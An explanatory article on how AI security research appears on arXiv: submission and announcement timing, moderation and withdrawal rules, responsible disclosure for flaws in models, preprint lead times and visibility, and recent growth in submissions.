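# arXiv Preprints and the Spread of AI Security Research

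## How arXiv works and what responsible disclosure means

arXiv is a free online server on which researchers publish papers before peer review, or without it. It dates from 1991, is now an independent nonprofit, and covers physics, mathematics, computer science and several neighbouring fields. A paper that its authors make public in this way is a preprint. Research on attacking machine-learning systems, and on defending them, usually appears there first. The name of that field is adversarial machine learning.

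Machine-learning researchers tend to post their results as soon as they have written them up. Security researchers who find a flaw in a product tell the vendor (the company or project responsible for it) and delay publication for a set time, a practice called responsible disclosure or coordinated disclosure. Both customs apply to a paper about an attack on an AI system in use. People disagree about whether early publication helps defenders of such systems more than attackers. Their arguments depend partly on how soon a paper appears, who looks at it beforehand, whom it reaches, and whether its authors can take it back.

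### From manuscript to reader

In November 2020, Lubin Meng, Jian Huang and colleagues posted the preprint *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* on arXiv. A brain-computer interface turns electrical signals from the brain into commands for a machine, and a backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model give the answer an attacker chooses. arXiv's index of that month's security papers, *Authors and titles for November 2020* (2020), lists the paper under cryptography and security, and also under machine learning, human-computer interaction and signal processing. An engineering journal published it more than two years later, in 2023.

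Under arXiv's current rules, an author must register an account before submitting a paper. New users, and users submitting to a category for the first time, may also need an endorsement from an established author. The author then uploads the manuscript and can attach data and programs, so a paper describing an attack can include the code for it. As arXiv explains in *Submission Guidelines*, the author must also grant it an irrevocable licence to distribute the work. Finally, the author clicks "Submit Article", and arXiv timestamps the paper at that moment.

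The paper then passes through the stages that arXiv describes in *Submission Status*. During "processing", arXiv analyses the files and the author cannot edit them. If nothing looks wrong, the paper moves to "submitted" and joins the queue for the next announcement. If an automated or human check raises a question, the paper goes "on hold" until arXiv's staff or moderators resolve it.

arXiv announces new papers in batches at 20:00 US Eastern time from Sunday to Thursday, and it closes each batch at 14:00 on a weekday. Under the schedule in *Availability of submissions*, the wait for a paper that is not put on hold is as follows.

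| Paper reaches arXiv (US Eastern time) | Paper becomes public | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, just before 14:00 | Monday 20:00 | 6 hours |
| Monday, just after 14:00 | Tuesday 20:00 | 30 hours |
| Thursday, just after 14:00 | Sunday 20:00 | 78 hours |
| Friday, just before 14:00 | Sunday 20:00 | 54 hours |
| Friday, just after 14:00 | Monday 20:00 | 78 hours |

Submitting a few minutes later on a Thursday afternoon can therefore delay a paper by three days. For a vendor in California, the delayed paper would come out at 17:00 local time on Sunday, when few security teams are fully staffed. Holidays make the wait longer. At Thanksgiving in 2020, papers submitted after 14:00 on Wednesday had to wait until 20:00 on Sunday, about 102 hours, according to arXiv's *Archive of News and Announcements through November 2020*.

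Holds add a delay that authors cannot predict. arXiv says in an undated support note, *Why is my submission on Hold?*, that most holds last under 48 hours, but in *Submission Status* it warns that they can take several days because of the volume of submissions. Planning for the longer delay is safer. Holds are uncommon in machine learning and security, and most papers in both categories appear within one or two working days.

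The date on an arXiv paper is the date it was submitted, and the public could not read the paper until hours or days later. Counting from that date therefore slightly overstates lead time, the interval between a paper's appearance on arXiv and its presentation at a conference or publication in a journal. arXiv assigns a paper's permanent identifier only when it announces the paper and will not back-date it, so a paper submitted on the afternoon of Friday 30 October 2026 would have a November number.

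On the night of the announcement, arXiv also emails the new abstracts to subscribers, who sign up by category in computer science (*Subscribe to daily listing emails*). A researcher who subscribes only to the security category will get a machine-learning paper's abstract only if the paper is also listed in that category.

### Two categories for one subject

Every paper on arXiv has one main category. Most work on attacking models goes into cs.LG (machine learning) or cs.CR (cryptography and security). arXiv's *Category Taxonomy* defines cs.LG as covering all aspects of machine-learning research, including robustness, explanation and fairness. Robustness is a model's ability to keep working when its inputs change, whether by accident or through tampering. arXiv defines cs.CR as covering all areas of cryptography and security and gives examples such as authentication and public-key cryptosystems,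 but does not mention machine learning.

An attack paper can fit either description. A study of why an image classifier fails on slightly altered photographs is about robustness and best suits readers who work on learning algorithms. Research on how an outsider could copy a company's model through its public interface is closer to classic security work on theft and access. Many papers both explain a weakness in how models learn and show what an intruder could gain from it.

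If a paper fits more than one category, its author can ask arXiv to cross-list it, so that it also appears in the other categories' listings and mailings. In *Crosslisting articles*, arXiv says that more than one or two cross-listings are rarely appropriate and that it removes bad ones. Meng and colleagues' paper had three, which seems defensible because it covers signals, people, learning and security. Moderators can also change a paper's main category, before or after it becomes public, so the category is not always the one the authors chose.

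Cross-listing makes the field hard to count. Adding up the cs.LG and cs.CR listings counts many attack papers twice, while counting only main categories credits each paper to one community when it reached two. Other papers may appear in neither list, because an attack on an image classifier or a chatbot can be filed under computer vision (cs.CV) or language processing (cs.CL) without being cross-listed to security.

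### What moderators check

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in their subjects. They look at whether a submission is in the right category, whether it has the form of a scholarly paper, and whether it is of interest to the researchers who read that category. They can decline a paper that lacks originality or significance, that contains plagiarised or falsified material, or that is really a course project or a research proposal. In some cases they ask an author to publish in a conventional journal first. arXiv has tightened its entry rules lately, with a limit on submissions that Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced in October and with year-long suspensions for unchecked AI output, which CERN Courier (2026) reported in *arXiv's one-strike rule on AI*.

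arXiv's moderators do not referee papers. A journal or conference referee reads the argument closely, questions the experiments and sends the authors comments. The moderators give no feedback, and their job does not include rerunning an attack to see whether it works. A new preprint may therefore describe a serious flaw in a widely used product, or an apparent flaw caused by a mistake in the authors' test, and its presence on arXiv does not help a reader tell which.

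Moderators also do not act as a safety check on disclosure. The grounds that arXiv lists for declining a paper mostly concern form, quality, originality and ownership. They do not include danger to a system in use or whether the vendor knows about the flaw. The list is not exhaustive, and arXiv reserves the right to decline anything, so a moderator could in principle stop a paper for either reason, but an author would be unwise to count on it. Moderators do treat submissions as privileged information, much as a referee would, so a paper on hold should not leak to other researchers.

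### What authors can and cannot take back

Until arXiv announces a paper, its authors can delete it or "unsubmit" it, which turns it back into a draft that they can edit and submit later, according to *Withdrawing an article*. Edits at this stage do not appear in the version history. If they submit just before 14:00 on a Monday, though, they have only about six hours to reconsider.

Once a paper is announced, arXiv treats every public version as a permanent part of the scientific record and considers removal only if the submitter had no legal right to grant the licence. A vendor's wish to keep a flaw quiet would not meet that test, nor would an author's regret. arXiv explains in *Submission Version Availability* that the record of earlier versions helps peer review and helps settle who had an idea first. Researchers therefore also have a motive to post early, because a dated preprint can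 prove priority over a rival.

Authors can still withdraw an announced paper, but the original version stays public. Suppose a team publishes an attack and learns a week later that the vendor has not fixed the flaw. The team submits a withdrawal form with a reason, and arXiv creates a second version, which readers see by default. That version shows a withdrawal notice and the reason but has no link to the full text. Anyone can still open the first version from the submission history and download the whole paper. The page for the first version has a banner marking the current version as withdrawn.

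Withdrawing an attack paper does not hide the method, and giving a candid reason, such as a flaw that is still open, can make matters worse by confirming to readers that the method still works. Replacing the paper with a censored version doesn't hide the method either, because earlier versions stay public, as arXiv notes in *To replace an article*. Withdrawn papers are also not hard to find. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, *WithdrarXiv*, from more than 14,000 of them and the comments that explained the withdrawals. By the time a paper is withdrawn, its abstract has gone out by email and other people may have saved the paper. Authors who want to keep part of an attack secret have to leave it out of the first public version.

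### The main kinds of attack

Adversarial machine learning covers attacks at every stage of a model's life. Evasion means altering an input so that an otherwise accurate model gets it wrong. For example, changes too slight for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. Poisoning means tampering with a model's training data so that the model behaves badly. A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants in a model and that has no effect until a particular trigger appears in the input. Privacy attacks use a model to recover information about its training data, including personal details meant to stay private. Model extraction means copying all or part of a model by sending it queries and studying the answers.

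Two other kinds of attack target language models in particular. A jailbreak is an input that bypasses a model's safety rules. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. Attackers can also exploit ordinary bugs in the software that runs a model, which may give them access to the computer it runs on.

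*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a July 2022 workshop of security practitioners, machine-learning researchers, lawyers and officials. Musser and colleagues found that attacks on machine-learning systems had mostly taken place in research settings, with some evidence of real hackers exploiting deep-learning systems, and they expected more attacks as companies put models to more uses. The workshop took place some months before the release of ChatGPT, so its picture of actual attacks is now old. The paper's account of how flaws in models differ from flaws in software has aged better because it rests on how models are made.

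### Responsible disclosure in software

Security researchers have developed their customs for disclosing software flaws over about forty years. *Securing AI*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, credits these customs with shortening, in many cases, the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. The disclosure process has four steps.

Responsible disclosure begins when a researcher who finds a flaw reports it to the vendor, in enough detail for the vendor's engineers to reproduce it, and tells nobody else. If the researcher cannot find the vendor or gets no reply, they can turn to a coordinating body, which passes the report on and keeps the parties talking.

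After reporting a flaw to the vendor, researchers wait for a period, called an embargo, before publishing. In software, this is commonly 90 days. The vendor uses the time to confirm the flaw, find out which versions are affected, and prepare a repair. Secrecy protects users only as long as nobody else finds the same flaw, and the risk that someone will grows with the length of the embargo. Many researchers publish when the embargo ends even if the vendor has not acted, arguing that a vendor with no deadline has little reason to hurry.

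The vendor then corrects the code and sends out a patch, an update that replaces the faulty version. Users are safe once they install it. Some install it within hours, and others take months.

Publication is the last step. The vendor issues a notice urging users to update, and the researcher describes the flaw, often with a demonstration. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme also assigns the flaw a unique identifier, as it aims to do for every publicly disclosed vulnerability, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. Other researchers use the description to look for similar mistakes elsewhere. Attackers also learn from it, but by this point a fix exists.

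arXiv does not fit neatly into this sequence. An author cannot park a finished paper there for the length of an embargo, since arXiv deletes a draft that nobody has touched for 14 days. The usual course is to keep the manuscript off the server and submit it near the end. If the researcher and the vendor agree to publish on a Tuesday evening, the researcher has to submit between 14:00 on Monday and 14:00 on Tuesday and hope that no moderator holds the paper. A hold at least errs on the safe side, because it can only make the paper later. And since arXiv does not give out identifiers in advance, the vendor cannot put a link to the paper in a notice that it prepares beforehand.

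### Why a trained model is harder to patch

The four steps assume that a fix exists and that the vendor can produce it within a few months. This is usually reasonable for ordinary software, because a programmer wrote the faulty lines, another can find and correct them, and every customer can install the same correction.

A trained model's behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical parameters, which training sets so that the model does well on its training data. A weakness arises, as Musser and colleagues put it, from "a complex interaction between training data and the training algorithm", so developers cannot fix it by replacing a faulty line of code. They often cannot predict such a weakness before they train the model, and afterwards they cannot try every possible input to find others.

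Removing the weakness may require retraining the model, which can be expensive, can make the model worse at its ordinary work, and is sometimes not feasible. CSET similarly concluded that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix only part of the problem, and that they cost money or reduce performance. A vendor who follows every step of responsible disclosure may therefore have only a partial fix, or none, when the embargo ends.

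Copies of a model also differ from one another more than copies of a program do. Some organisations retrain their models continually on new data, so a flaw may vanish or return without anyone intending it. Others adapt one central model for many devices or customers. An attack or defence that works on one version may therefore fail on another. A vendor can change a model for every user at once if it runs the model on its own servers, but it cannot recall parameters it has released for download.

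It is not always clear what counts as a flaw. Musser and colleagues borrow a definition from a standard guide to coordinated disclosure, which says a vulnerability is a set of conditions that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. That policy is usually clear for software but may not be for a model. In their example, a facial-recognition system fails to identify a person in sunglasses. The person may be attacking the system or may just be out on a sunny day, and the effect on the model is the same. If a researcher reports such a failure, the vendor may reply that it is a known limitation and that there is nothing to embargo.

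Still, the difference is one of degree. Musser and colleagues note that existing security frameworks are general enough to cover flaws in models. They distinguish an AI model, which is the trained parameters, from an AI system, which also includes the surrounding software, sensors, rules and hardware. When a model is hard to fix, a vendor can often fix the system instead by restricting what the public interface returns, filtering inputs and outputs, or limiting what the model has permission to do. Security specialists call such measures mitigations because they make an attack harder or less harmful without removing its cause. Musser and colleagues expected developers to rely on mitigations more than on full repairs, and to leave systems online with publicly known flaws.

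CSET concluded that disclosure should change. If vendors cannot fully secure their models, users and their security teams have to decide what risks to accept, so they need to hear about flaws directly. CSET also wanted disclosures to include working demonstrations more often. A defender can often tell from a software version number whether a flaw is present, but when a model has adapted to one customer's data, the surest test may be to try the attack. This advice conflicts with the older practice of withholding details, because attackers can use the same demonstrations. CSET judged at the time that such demonstrations were brittle, often failed in practice, and were more useful for warning people than for carrying out attacks.

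## How early preprints appear and who notices them

When a paper from a leading security conference is also on arXiv, it has usually been there for about five months by the time the conference opens. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) measured this gap in *TopVenues*, using a database they built for people writing literature reviews. The database holds 9,925 records from eleven conferences and journals, nearly all from 2019 or later. They searched 27,749 preprints from arXiv's security category, cs.CR, dated 2022 to 2026, for the 2,537 papers that four top-ranked security conferences published in 2024 and 2025. They found 742 of the conference papers, or 29.2%.

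| Conference | Papers, 2024–2025 | Found on arXiv | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security Symposium | 857 | 243 | 28.4% |
| ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) | 813 | 237 | 29.2% |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 516 | 153 | 29.7% |
| Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) | 351 | 109 | 31.1% |

The median lead time among the 742 papers was 154 days. A quarter of the papers had lead times of 47 days or less, and a tenth had lead times of 442 days or more. Barbieri and colleagues measured to the first day of the month in which each conference meets, so the lead time for a single paper can be off by a few weeks.

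A lead over the conference is not always a lead over peer review. For its 2027 symposium, USENIX, the association that runs USENIX Security, set a second submission deadline of 26 January, with decisions on 6 May and the meeting in August. Counting to 1 August, authors submit 187 days ahead and hear the result 87 days ahead. On that timetable, a paper posted 47 days before the conference has already passed review, while one posted 154 days before is still with the reviewers. (For papers in the earlier of the two rounds, which had a deadline in August 2026, review is over by then too.)

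The reviewed version of a paper also sometimes appears before the conference. USENIX plans to post papers from the earlier round on its website after 14 January 2027, about seven months before the symposium, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy promises to publish accepted papers as soon as their authors submit final copies. If the 2024 and 2025 meetings worked similarly, arXiv was the only public source for some of these papers for much less than five months.

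### What the match rate leaves out

Barbieri and colleagues treated a preprint and a conference paper as the same work if they shared at least one author, matched by surname and first initial, and had similar titles. They measured similarity by dividing the number of words the titles shared by the number of distinct words across both, and required a result of at least 0.55. For example, two titles with ten distinct words between them had to share at least six.

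This rule misses a preprint when its authors completely rewrite the title. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a medical-imaging preprint that went through four titles. It began as "Fully Convolutional Network-based Multi-Task Learning for Rectum and Rectal Cancer Segmentation" and ended as "Reducing the Model Variance of Rectal Cancer Segmentation Network". The first and last titles share four of about 18 words, a score of 0.22.

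Preprints fairly often change title before publication. Lin and colleagues traced 66% of 141,961 computer-science preprints from 2008 to 2017 to a published paper with the same title and 11% to one with a different title, so roughly one in seven published preprints had changed title. The 11% is approximate because the language model they used to match titles was right in only 78% of test cases. The looser rule in *TopVenues* would also catch some of the smaller changes.

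The count can also be too high if a paper is matched to an unrelated preprint with a similar title and an author with the same surname and initial. This is probably rare, since 695 of the 742 matches have identical titles once formatting is ignored. Still, Barbieri and colleagues warn against reading 29.2% as a guaranteed minimum.

They also searched only cs.CR, so they missed attack papers filed under other arXiv categories without a cross-listing to security. They missed papers that appeared early only on an author's website or on the Cryptology ePrint Archive, a separate server for cryptography.

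The sample covers all of security, from hardware to web privacy, and the study gives no separate rate for papers about AI. That rate may well be higher, because machine-learning researchers adopted arXiv sooner than most other computer scientists. Sutton and Gong (2017) found that the share of papers from 63 selective computer-science conferences that were also on arXiv rose from under 1% in 2007 to 23% in 2017. In machine learning, the 2017 share was above 60%. Of the papers accepted to the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 48% were on arXiv before the conference announced its decisions.

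It is hard to say how far security lagged behind in 2017. Sutton and Gong included three of the four security conferences in *TopVenues*, leaving out NDSS, but none of the three appears in their 2017 table, which covers conferences with at least ten papers on arXiv. Perhaps few security researchers posted there, or the three may have been among the roughly one-third of the 63 conferences that had no 2017 entries yet in the bibliography that supplied the data.

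Research on the security of language models has grown quickly in the reviewed literature. Barbieri and colleagues found 288 papers in a keyword search of the whole database, including the survey journals. One dates from 2021, none from 2022, ten from 2023, 73 from 2024 and 152 from 2025. The other 52 are dated 2026 and all come from survey journals, because the database had no conference proceedings for that year. The 152 papers from 2025 are about 8% of that year's records. If they followed the general pattern, arXiv readers could have seen many of them in late 2024 or early 2025.

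### How old the tested models are

A new preprint can describe an old model because vendors replace language models often. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, collected 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that compared language models with each other or with some standard. For each publication, she counted the days between the release of the newest model tested and the publication's appearance online. The table gives the median age of the newest model in days, with the number of publications in brackets.

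| Year | Preprints | Journal articles | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 142 (35) | 261 (147) | 266.5 (8) |
| 2024 | 226 (42) | 504 (445) | 359 (10) |
| 2025 | 307 (17) | 564 (399) | 368.5 (8) |
| 2026, to 28 November | 228 (49) | 569 (631) | 761 (51) |
| All years | 218 (143) | 504.5 (1,622) | 509 (77) |

Overall, the newest model was a median of 218 days old in preprints and 509 days old in conference papers. The conference figure is uncertain because it comes from only 77 papers, 51 of them from 2026, when the median was much higher than in earlier years.

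Research can be out of date before it is submitted, so the difference of about 290 days between the two medians doesn't measure the delay that conferences add. Gabashvili could find the date the journal received the manuscript for 545 of the journal articles. The newest model each one studied was already a median of 299 days old on that date, and the journal then took a median of 137 days to publish. Of the 494 articles that came out after the vendor had released a successor to the model, 398 (81%) were already out of date when the journal received them, so faster peer review would not have kept them current.

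Preprints covered newer models even by this stricter comparison. After adjusting for the year and for how she had found each study, Gabashvili estimated that models in preprints were 109 days younger at posting than models in journal manuscripts were on receipt, with a 95% confidence interval of 66 to 152 days. However, the preprints and manuscripts were different studies rather than versions of the same ones, and people who post preprints may work faster or choose newer models to begin with. In a fuller analysis that also accounted for the discipline and the particular model, publication format was no longer significantly associated with model age.

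In 2026, 97% of the publications in the sample whose model had a known successor came out after that successor. Health research accounts for 1,426 of the 1,845 publications in the sample. Clinical studies may need ethical approval and panels of doctors, whereas a security researcher can often start testing a chatbot on the day of its release. Papers about attacks may well be more current as a result, though the delay probably affects them too. A vendor who reads a new preprint about a flaw may therefore have to check whether its current model also has the flaw, although the older model may still be in use.

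### Choosing preprints by their authors

About 7,000 preprints a year now enter cs.CR, or some 27 in each of the five weekly announcements. A security team following the field has to choose which to read, and one obvious way is to look for familiar names. Barbieri and colleagues tested how well this works on the 5,185 cs.CR preprints submitted in 2023, of which 330 had appeared at the four leading conferences by the end of 2025. They checked whether a list of people who had published at those conferences before 2023 could pick out the 330.

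| Who must have published before 2023 | Preprints selected | Later at the four conferences | Share of those selected | Share of the 330 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all preprints) | 5,185 | 330 | 6.4% | 100% |
| Any author, at one of the four conferences | 1,872 | 298 | 15.9% | 90.3% |
| Last author, at one of the four | 1,176 | 237 | 20.2% | 71.8% |
| First author, at one of the four | 523 | 138 | 26.4% | 41.8% |
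| Any author, at any security venue in the database | 2,410 | 308 | 12.8% | 93.3% |

Requiring at least one previously published author, in any position, removes almost two thirds of the preprints but keeps 298 of the 330 that later reached the four conferences. Of the selected preprints, 15.9% reached one of these conferences, compared with just under 1% of the rejected ones (32 of 3,313). A selected preprint was therefore 16.5 times as likely to reach one as a rejected preprint, which is the study's headline result. For someone deciding what to read, it is more useful to know that choosing from the selected preprints instead of all of them raises the chance of picking a future conference paper from 6.4% to 15.9%, or 2.5 times. Five out of six selected preprints still did not reach any of the four conferences in the period covered.

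The filter gave similar results for preprints from 2022. It predicts where papers end up but does not explain why. A researcher with a record at these conferences may do better work, know what the reviewers want, have a larger budget, or submit there more often. Someone with equally good results might send them to a machine-learning conference, which the study would count as a miss. Barbieri and colleagues call the relationship a correlation for this reason.

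For newcomers, the table is more encouraging than it looks. Only 138 of the 330 successful preprints had a first author with an earlier paper at the four conferences. In computer science, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, so in 192 cases someone without such a record probably led the research. But 160 of those 192 had a co-author who did have one. Newcomers get in regularly, mostly in the company of someone who has been there before. (The database starts in 2019, so a few of these "newcomers" may be people returning after a long break.)

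Readers who apply the filter never open a preprint by a newcomer without an experienced co-author. If enough readers do the same, the preprint will collect fewer comments and citations, which makes it harder for the newcomer to build the record needed to pass the filter. Vendors also have reason to be cautious, because the filter predicts acceptance at a conference, which depends on novelty and presentation as well as on whether an attack works. Nobody has counted how many of the 3,313 rejected preprints described a real flaw in a product. A company that wants early warning would do better to search every new abstract for the names of its own products, and to use authors' records only to decide what to read first.

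### How many specialists see a preprint

Even people who work on a subject miss most of the preprints about it. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked reviewers at ICML 2021 whether they had seen particular submissions outside their reviewing, for instance on arXiv, on social media or in a seminar. All the papers were on arXiv, and the organisers had matched them to reviewers by research interest. Reviewers said yes in 635 of 7,594 cases (8.4%). The figure was 20.5% at a much smaller conference on economics and computation, which has a closer community.

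At ICML, reviewers had seen 10.9% of preprints with an author from one of the ten top-ranked groups of institutions, compared with 7.2% of the rest. The correlation between rank and visibility was weak (0.06), and Rastogi and colleagues caution that this gap may arise because well-known institutions work on more fashionable topics.

Time on arXiv seems to have made little difference to whether reviewers had seen a preprint. They had seen 8.1% of the ICML preprints posted in the month before the submission deadline and 8.6% of those posted earlier. These were different papers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a preprint gets most of its attention soon after it appears. If so, awareness does not necessarily keep growing throughout a five-month lead time.

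The best evidence on a preprint's first hours comes from physics. arXiv's daily listings used to show new papers roughly in the order they arrived, and Dietrich (2007), in *The Importance of Being First*, found that astrophysics papers at the top of the list later received about twice as many citations as those further down. This was partly because authors competed for the top places by submitting just after the daily deadline, and tended to do so with their better papers.

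Haque and Ginsparg (2009) separated the two effects using arXiv's submission times for 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2004. They assumed that anyone who submitted within ten minutes of the deadline wanted a high position, and that anyone who submitted more than half an hour later did not care. On quiet days, some papers from the later group appeared near the top anyway. Those in the first three places received a median of 12 citations over the following years, against 9 for papers in places 10 to 40. Papers that reached first place by accident had a 44% advantage.

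Luck put those papers at the top, so their advantage comes close to showing cause and effect, which few studies of attention can do. The advantage was measured on a single day, because arXiv's monthly archive keeps papers in order but does not mark where each day's list begins. Papers submitted early did better still, with a median of 20 citations, which shows how much of the raw difference came from authors choosing which papers to submit early.

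It is less clear whether the same happens in computer science today. A cs.CR mailing now lists roughly 30 papers, about as many as an astrophysics mailing did then, but readers may go through it differently. Haque and Ginsparg returned to the subject in *Last but not Least* (2010) and found that papers near the end of the list also gained readers and citations. One reason is that a second page on arXiv's site showed recent papers in reverse order, and about 85% of computer scientists who read the listings on the web used that page. An author who submits just after the deadline to get a high place also waits longest for publication.

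### Social media and citations

Many machine-learning researchers hear of new papers from a few busy accounts on X, formerly Twitter. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied two of them, run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. These were the only accounts they found that regularly shared new arXiv preprints, had a large audience and did not focus on self-promotion. Together, the accounts had shared more than 9,000 papers by October 2023. Half of the posts came within a day of the paper appearing on arXiv, and 95% within a week. The researchers tried to match each shared paper with an unshared one from the same venue and year, on a similar topic and with authors of similar standing. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their counterparts, and those that Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, against 12.

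The people behind these accounts choose what to share, and they may simply be good at spotting papers that others will cite. To check for this, Weissburg and colleagues compared conference reviewers' scores for 939 of the pairs and found no significant difference. They then used the scores to adjust for hidden differences in quality. The estimated effect of sharing shrank but stayed above zero in every version of the analysis.

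That makes a real effect plausible but doesn't prove it. The adjustment works only if reviewers' scores reflect the same hidden qualities that attract citations, and a paper can be exciting to read about without scoring well. Weissburg and colleagues also matched papers by year rather than exact date, so the shared papers may have been public for longer than the papers they were matched with. They cite two randomised trials in other fields, by Tonia and colleagues in 2016 and by Branch and colleagues in 2023, which found that promotion on Twitter had no significant effect on citations. Those trials are stronger evidence about causation, though accounts with far more followers could have effects that smaller ones do not. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) also points to selection, since it found that scientists with more followers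 tend to post about papers with higher impact.

*Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) covers 4,392 papers from 16 computer-science conferences between 2007 and 2016, none of them a security conference. All the papers were on arXiv, some from before the conference accepted them and some only from afterwards. Papers posted before acceptance received 65% more citations in the following calendar year than those posted afterwards, after adjusting for the conference, the authors' standing and time on arXiv.

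Early posting might bring citations by getting a result in front of readers before a rival's, or authors might be more likely to post early when they are proud of a paper. Feldman and colleagues could not measure paper quality, say their finding is not causal, and call for a randomised experiment. Until then, a researcher deciding whether to post an attack early cannot assume that doing so will bring 65% more citations.

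### Anonymous review and public preprints

Security conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, yet they let authors post the same paper on arXiv under their names. In its 2027 call for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy allows authors to post a preprint, give talks and report flaws to vendors while their paper is under review. It asks them not to advertise their results widely and forbids them to contact reviewers about the submission. USENIX has similar rules. It promises that its reviewers will not go out of their way to identify authors, and in return asks authors to avoid publicity that seems intended to reveal their identities to reviewers.

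Other conferences have been stricter. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences cover language processing, used to forbid authors to post or discuss a submission online from a month before the deadline until the end of the review. Such a rule would be awkward in security, because a team that finds a flaw in a product needs to tell the vendor, and the vendor may want to warn its users before the review ends.

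The looser rules depend on reviewers not looking for the papers they review, but many do. In an anonymous survey by Rastogi and colleagues, 36% of the ICML reviewers who replied said they had deliberately searched online for a paper they were reviewing. Only 16% of reviewers replied, and those who had searched may have been less willing to answer, so the true share could be higher. Reviewers who subscribe to the cs.CR mailing can also learn authors' names without searching, because it includes them with the abstract. A public notice about a flaw may also identify the authors, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy tells them to leave full CVE identifiers, the public reference numbers for flaws, out of their submissions.

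Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied whether posting a paper early helps it get accepted. They used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. They took 1,486 papers from the 2018 to 2022 meetings that had been posted to arXiv before the review deadline, and paired each with a similar paper that had not. In the study's group of 564 papers on topics such as robustness and adversarial examples, 19% had appeared early, compared with 17% overall.

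ICLR accepted the early papers about 10 percentage points more often than their counterparts. But the early papers also received more than twice as many citations over three years, which suggests that they were better in ways the matching had missed. Elazar and colleagues therefore used later citations as a proxy for quality. If early papers were 10 points more likely to be accepted and 7 points more likely to become highly cited, for example, the method would attribute 7 of the 10 points to quality and the remaining 3 to early posting.

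They ran this calculation in nine ways, counting citations over one, two or three years and defining "highly cited" as the top half, quarter or tenth. In seven of the nine, the remaining effect was below 4 points, and in four it was not statistically significant. With the two measures they considered most reliable, the effects were −2.6 and 2.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

The method assumes that early posting does not itself bring a paper more citations. If it does, as some readers of Feldman and colleagues' result might suppose, the method subtracts too much and underestimates the effect on acceptance. Elazar and colleagues reduced this risk by counting citations from the day each paper first became public, so early papers did not get extra time to collect them, but they acknowledge that nobody can check the assumption with the available data.

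The study also found no sign that early posting helps famous authors more than others. Before the adjustment for quality, the estimated advantage was about 2 points for authors from the ten leading institutions and about 12 points for everyone else, the opposite of what critics of preprints had feared. The margins of error overlapped, so the difference may be due to chance, and the study could have missed a small benefit for one group.

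ACL dropped its ban on 12 January 2024, about six months after Elazar and colleagues posted their preprint. They say they will probably never know whether the preprint influenced the decision. Repeating their analysis for security would require a list of papers that a security conference rejected, but the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and USENIX both keep submissions confidential.

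## Submission growth and arXiv's tighter entry rules

arXiv received almost twice as many papers in September 2026 as it had two years earlier. Boboris, announcing the limit on submissions the next day, gave the counts for September of 2016, 2024 and 2026. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, gives the count for November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) has the count for October 2026, the first month under the limit.

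| Month | Submissions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | 329 |
| November 2022 | 17,271 | 576 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 686 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 1,345 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | 1,360 |

Submissions grew by about 10% a year from 2016 to 2024 and by about 40% a year after that. Papers submitted in September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about two for every nine papers. According to Cutts, arXiv has some 300 volunteer moderators, so dividing that month's papers equally would have given each about 135. CERN Courier reported in July that rejection rates had risen and that the number of papers held for review had risen even faster, so readers do not see all of the increase.

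### Growth in machine learning and security

Computer science supplies nearly half of arXiv's papers. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823 computer science papers for the year, up from 47,408 in 2019. That is about 11,400 a month, compared with the average of roughly 24,000 for all fields that Physics Today reported at the time.

Figures for the two categories that carry most attack research are rougher because arXiv's monthly lists include cross-listed papers. *Authors and titles for September 2025* (2025) has at least 740 entries for cs.CR, and *Authors and titles for January 2026* (2026) has at least 3,460 for cs.LG. The daily cs.LG list for Friday 12 June 2026, *Machine Learning* (2026), had 314 entries, of which 121 were new papers and the rest were cross-listings and revised versions. Skimming the new papers' abstracts at one minute each would take about two hours.

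Two accounts of arXiv's announcement disagree about which submissions grew sixfold. Gault (2026), writing for the news site 404 Media, said that computer science submissions had sextupled in two years. Avasthi (2026), a supporter of preprints who opposes the limit, gave the sixfold figure for cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence. arXiv's totals support her version. In January 2025, the slowest month of that year, arXiv published 8,432 computer science papers. Six times that is 50,592, more than arXiv received in all fields in September 2026.

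Avasthi also wrote that the other categories had doubled, which is slightly too high. If arXiv as a whole didn't quite double and cs.AI grew sixfold, the other categories combined must have less than doubled. The sixfold figure is therefore a poor guide to growth in security, where cs.CR's yearly intake has risen by only about a third since 2023.

### Peer review for surveys and position papers

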